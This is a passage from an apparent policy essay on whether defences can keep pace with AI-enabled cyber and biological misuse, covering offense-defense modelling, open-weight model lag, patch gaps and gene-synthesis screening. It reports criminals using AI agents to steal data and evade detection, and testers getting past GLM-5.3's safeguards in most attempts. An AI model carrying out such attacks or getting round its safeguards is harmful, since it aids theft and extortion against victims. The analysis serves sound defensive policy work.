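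A larger trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. By a rough calculation, it would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate without AI. After seeing the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. Those forecasts came before the reanalysis of the AI's mistakes and now look low. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

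Such trials take a long time compared with how long a model stays current. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. The explanation of why AI had helped so little followed that November. Between the two publications, Anthropic alone issued safety assessments of at least four new models.

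## Can defences adapt as fast as AI capability spreads?

Like the people who run laboratory trials, defenders face new models before they have finished dealing with the old ones. Kelly expects society to use AI to stop the abuse of AI. Whether it can depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from better tools, and on which side gets them first.

### Who gains when both sides improve?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, the increase tends to help the attacker if investment is low and the defender if it is already high. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an invader can go round it, but a wall twice as long closes the border. In 1940 the German army went round France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better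 if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

They apply the same reasoning to software. Attackers search a program for flaws to exploit, and defenders search it for flaws to repair. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random, then on average:

*usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N*

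The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws. The last column, an addition to their model, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If an attacker and a defender each find two flaws in a system, the defender has probably missed both of the attacker's. A tool that lets each side find five leaves the attacker with more usable flaws. When each side finds more than five, the defender has repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

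The last column is less comforting, because if one flaw is enough to break in, the defender gains very little until it has found almost all the flaws. But many attacks need several flaws in succession, and a defender can stop these without finding every flaw.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them. Programmers add new flaws all the time, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win in the long run only if tools can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. But attackers and defenders who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

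Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and there are good reasons to doubt that their result applies there. Defenders win in their model because they can eventually cover every weak point. A software company can send a fix to all its users overnight, but nobody can update human immune systems that way, and there is no known limit to the number of possible pathogens. Finding a biological threat also doesn't reveal how to stop it, and there is still no vaccine for HIV, which scientists identified in 1983.

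But diseases spread by only a few routes. Defenders might be able to block all of them, for instance with clean indoor air and good masks, even though they can't prepare for every virus. The model therefore supports investing in these measures as well as in vaccines against particular diseases.

### How long is the head start?

In the model, both sides get better tools at the same time, but an AI company can give a new AI model to defenders first. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the resulting head start an "adaptation buffer". It lasts from when a capability appears in a leading model until that capability is widely available, for example in an open-weight model.

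If a defence takes twelve months to build and open-weight models catch up after five, the adaptation lag is seven months.

Researchers have estimated how far open-weight models are behind closed ones in several ways. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates based on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of the index for computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and simulated networks to attack, and published its first estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and counts the days since a closed model first reached it.

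| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, best Chinese model | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American model | December 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap in cyber capability between downloadable and closed models has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became downloadable in November. It performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, a lag of about five months.

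These figures show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly. The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

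A large difference in scores can still disappear quickly. In July, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). About four months later, Moonshot released the weights of a much stronger successor.

The cost of running an attack does little to extend defenders' head start. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with leading Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

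### What have small groups of hackers done with AI?

Criminals can already misuse AI without waiting for open-weight models. Anthropic's misuse report, which described the Yemeni weapons cell, also covers hackers who used Claude. A political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals out for money and a Russian espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators.

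An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and stealing data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, hackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A Russian operator used AI agents to rebuild its tools whenever security software began to recognise them. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to detect their tools, but this now delays attackers much less.

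These cases are the best evidence so far that AI can replace an attacker's helpers, and the hackers did not even use Anthropic's strongest models. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and nobody knows what the same people would have managed without AI. The harm was mostly theft, espionage and extortion, which are far less destructive than the catastrophe Joy feared.

Official figures don't reliably show whether total harm has risen. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI grew from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024, before AI models could carry out sophisticated attacks on their own. Fraud made up 83% of the 2024 losses. Reported ransomware losses were only about $12 million, because the FBI leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs.

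That year, a single ransomware attack on the American medical payments company Change Healthcare cost the company's owner about $3 billion. A criminal group had therefore already passed the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's AI laws without today's AI models. A rise in attacks of this kind would hardly show in the FBI's total.

The spread of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a more direct test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected defenders. Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. By the end of the summer, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

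Some people had warned of disaster if a model like Mythos Preview got into criminal hands. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. He thought hacking would have increased, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers the industry a poor indicator of new harm because it has such a long history of hacks.

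Lambert is right that the predicted disaster did not follow immediately. But two or three months is a short test.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

During their head start, defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

Attackers were already exploiting new software flaws faster than organisations repaired them. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only 54% of flaws in the devices that connect them to the internet, with a median repair time of 32 days. The two companies studied different flaws, so their figures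 are not directly comparable, but the gap between five days and 32 is wide.

AI makes delays in delivering software repairs more dangerous. Software makers often publish the code of a repair before it reaches users, and attackers can see from the code that there is a flaw to exploit. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered. The model produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

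The earlier example, in which AI sped up everyone's technical work but not approval and installation, therefore has a real counterpart. One possible remedy is to deliver repairs sooner. This is easier for a browser, which can update itself overnight, than for a hospital, which may have to test each repair on equipment that patients are using. Some older hospital machines never get the repairs.

Rushing security fixes can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted flights and hospitals. Such failures are likely to become more common if organisations have to install more fixes with less time to test them.

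The capacity of security staff is another limit. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that security incident responders were under strain in October, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. That may be true for a few months, but exhausted responders could handle little more if a larger wave of incidents came. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

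### A warning before the attack

Defenders got an unusually early warning about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the American government, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

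The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The two companies had planned to switch their systems to these standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Open-weight models have been matching the cyber abilities of leading models about four to seven months after the leading models are released. Since the models that found the weaknesses were still unreleased, both companies could plausibly finish before an open-weight model finds them too.

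Many other organisations will take longer. The American government had aimed to move its systems by 2035. If the weaknesses turn out to let someone read protected messages, switching also won't protect those that have already been copied.

Defenders were lucky that replacements already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for post-quantum standards in 2016 because it was worried about future quantum computers, and it published the first ones eight years later. If it had started only when the AI companies sent their warning, a head start of a few months would have helped very little.

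AI can also test replacements before anyone relies on them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The discovery affected no system in use, so it was much less disruptive than it would have been after adoption.

### Slower defences

Biology has fewer defences that anyone can install in a few months. The one closest to the attacker is gene-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the customer's identity and whether the sequence is dangerous. Members of an industry consortium founded in 2009 screen voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the market. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is also voluntary.

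The American government made screening a condition for federally funded research from spring 2025. Weeks later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. Governments have spent more than fifteen years moving from voluntary screening towards binding rules. Screening 80% of the market is a useful obstacle, but a determined buyer can still look for a seller that doesn't screen carefully.

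The screening software can improve much faster than the law. Researchers at Microsoft discovered that AI design tools had exposed a weakness in the software (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Science*). They warned the companies privately, helped them develop a repair, and published only afterwards. The repaired software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI later took much the same approach with cryptography.

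Disease surveillance determines how early the response to an attack begins, though it cannot prevent the attack. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The delay usually comes before that assessment. The first known Covid-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019, and the organization learned of the outbreak on 31 December. If cases double every week, an outbreak grows sixteenfold during a four-week delay.

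Sequencing the genetic material in sewage, or in samples from air travellers, could detect an unknown virus before doctors notice a pattern of illness. Existing programmes are mostly voluntary and cover few places. A country with the laboratories and money could set one up within months, so sequencing is one of the few biological defences that might keep pace with AI.

Vaccines take longer. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. G7 leaders have endorsed a non-binding goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days. Even that would be too slow for an uncontained outbreak. If cases double weekly, each initial case becomes about 20,000 after 100 days. If masks, clean air and isolation slow the doubling time to a month, each becomes about ten. Fast vaccines are therefore much more valuable in a society that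 can also slow the spread.

AI developers can act faster than any of these institutions because they can restrict a model before releasing it. The law requires little of them. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them decide what a model may do. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce major risks. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

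Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to restrict the model. In October The Next Web reported that this had cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. By a crude calculation, the removal cancelled about a sixth of three months' improvement, so it set the model back by roughly two weeks, or less if someone retrains it.

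Even so, two weeks is better than nothing, and other open-weight developers have done less. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models.

### Resilience or restriction?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should rely mainly on resilience. They think restrictions on access to AI would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, so a mistake by one of them could harm everyone. They also point out that a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful use from harmless use. A persuasive email may be advertising or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Email providers and banks have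 more of this context, so they are often better placed to stop the fraud.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restrictions on AI become less practical as more developers can build a given capability, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, a law could punish fraud, a bank could delay suspicious payments, and an insurer could compensate the victim, whichever AI model the fraudster used.

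Toner likewise thinks that stopping the spread of a capability would require ever more intrusive controls, because the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling. She would rather use the buffer to prepare. But her argument still depends on some restriction, since there would be no buffer without some limit on access.

In the numerical example, if attackers and defenders each find eight of the ten flaws, attackers have 1.6 usable flaws on average. If a temporary restriction gives only defenders the better tool, and attackers find just two flaws, the average falls to 0.4. Restricting everyone would make things worse in this case, because if each side found only five flaws, attackers would have 2.5 usable ones on average. The best policy in the model is to give defenders the tool early and not to rely on attackers staying without it for long.

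Supporters of open models warn against leaving defenders without tools. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used one to help defend itself during a security breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

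Both can be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model the same day. A small hospital has to wait for suppliers, budgets and staff, even if the model is free. It would benefit more from security funding, or from a law requiring suppliers to support old equipment, than from further argument about openness.

The case for resilience is strongest for fraud and most hacking. These crimes are frequent, so defenders can learn from each attack and check whether their measures work. Victims can often recover, and the same tools help both attackers and defenders find flaws. Restricting AI's general ability to write code or email would also burden many honest users.

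Restriction makes more sense where one successful attack could kill thousands, defences take years to develop and few people have a legitimate need for the capability. Detailed help with making dangerous viruses meets all three conditions better than help with programming does. A society can't learn from repeated engineered epidemics the way a bank learns from repeated fraud. Restrictions on AI may delay the spread of such help by only a few months at a time, too little time to develop and distribute a vaccine for each new threat.

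Controls on physical materials still work after a new open-weight model is released, because someone with excellent advice from an AI still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work. Gene-synthesis screening is a restriction too, but it applies to a few hundred companies rather than to everyone with a computer, and it places little burden on honest customers. It is therefore easier to justify than Bostrom's universal surveillance, and it is probably more durable than any safeguard inside a model that people can download.
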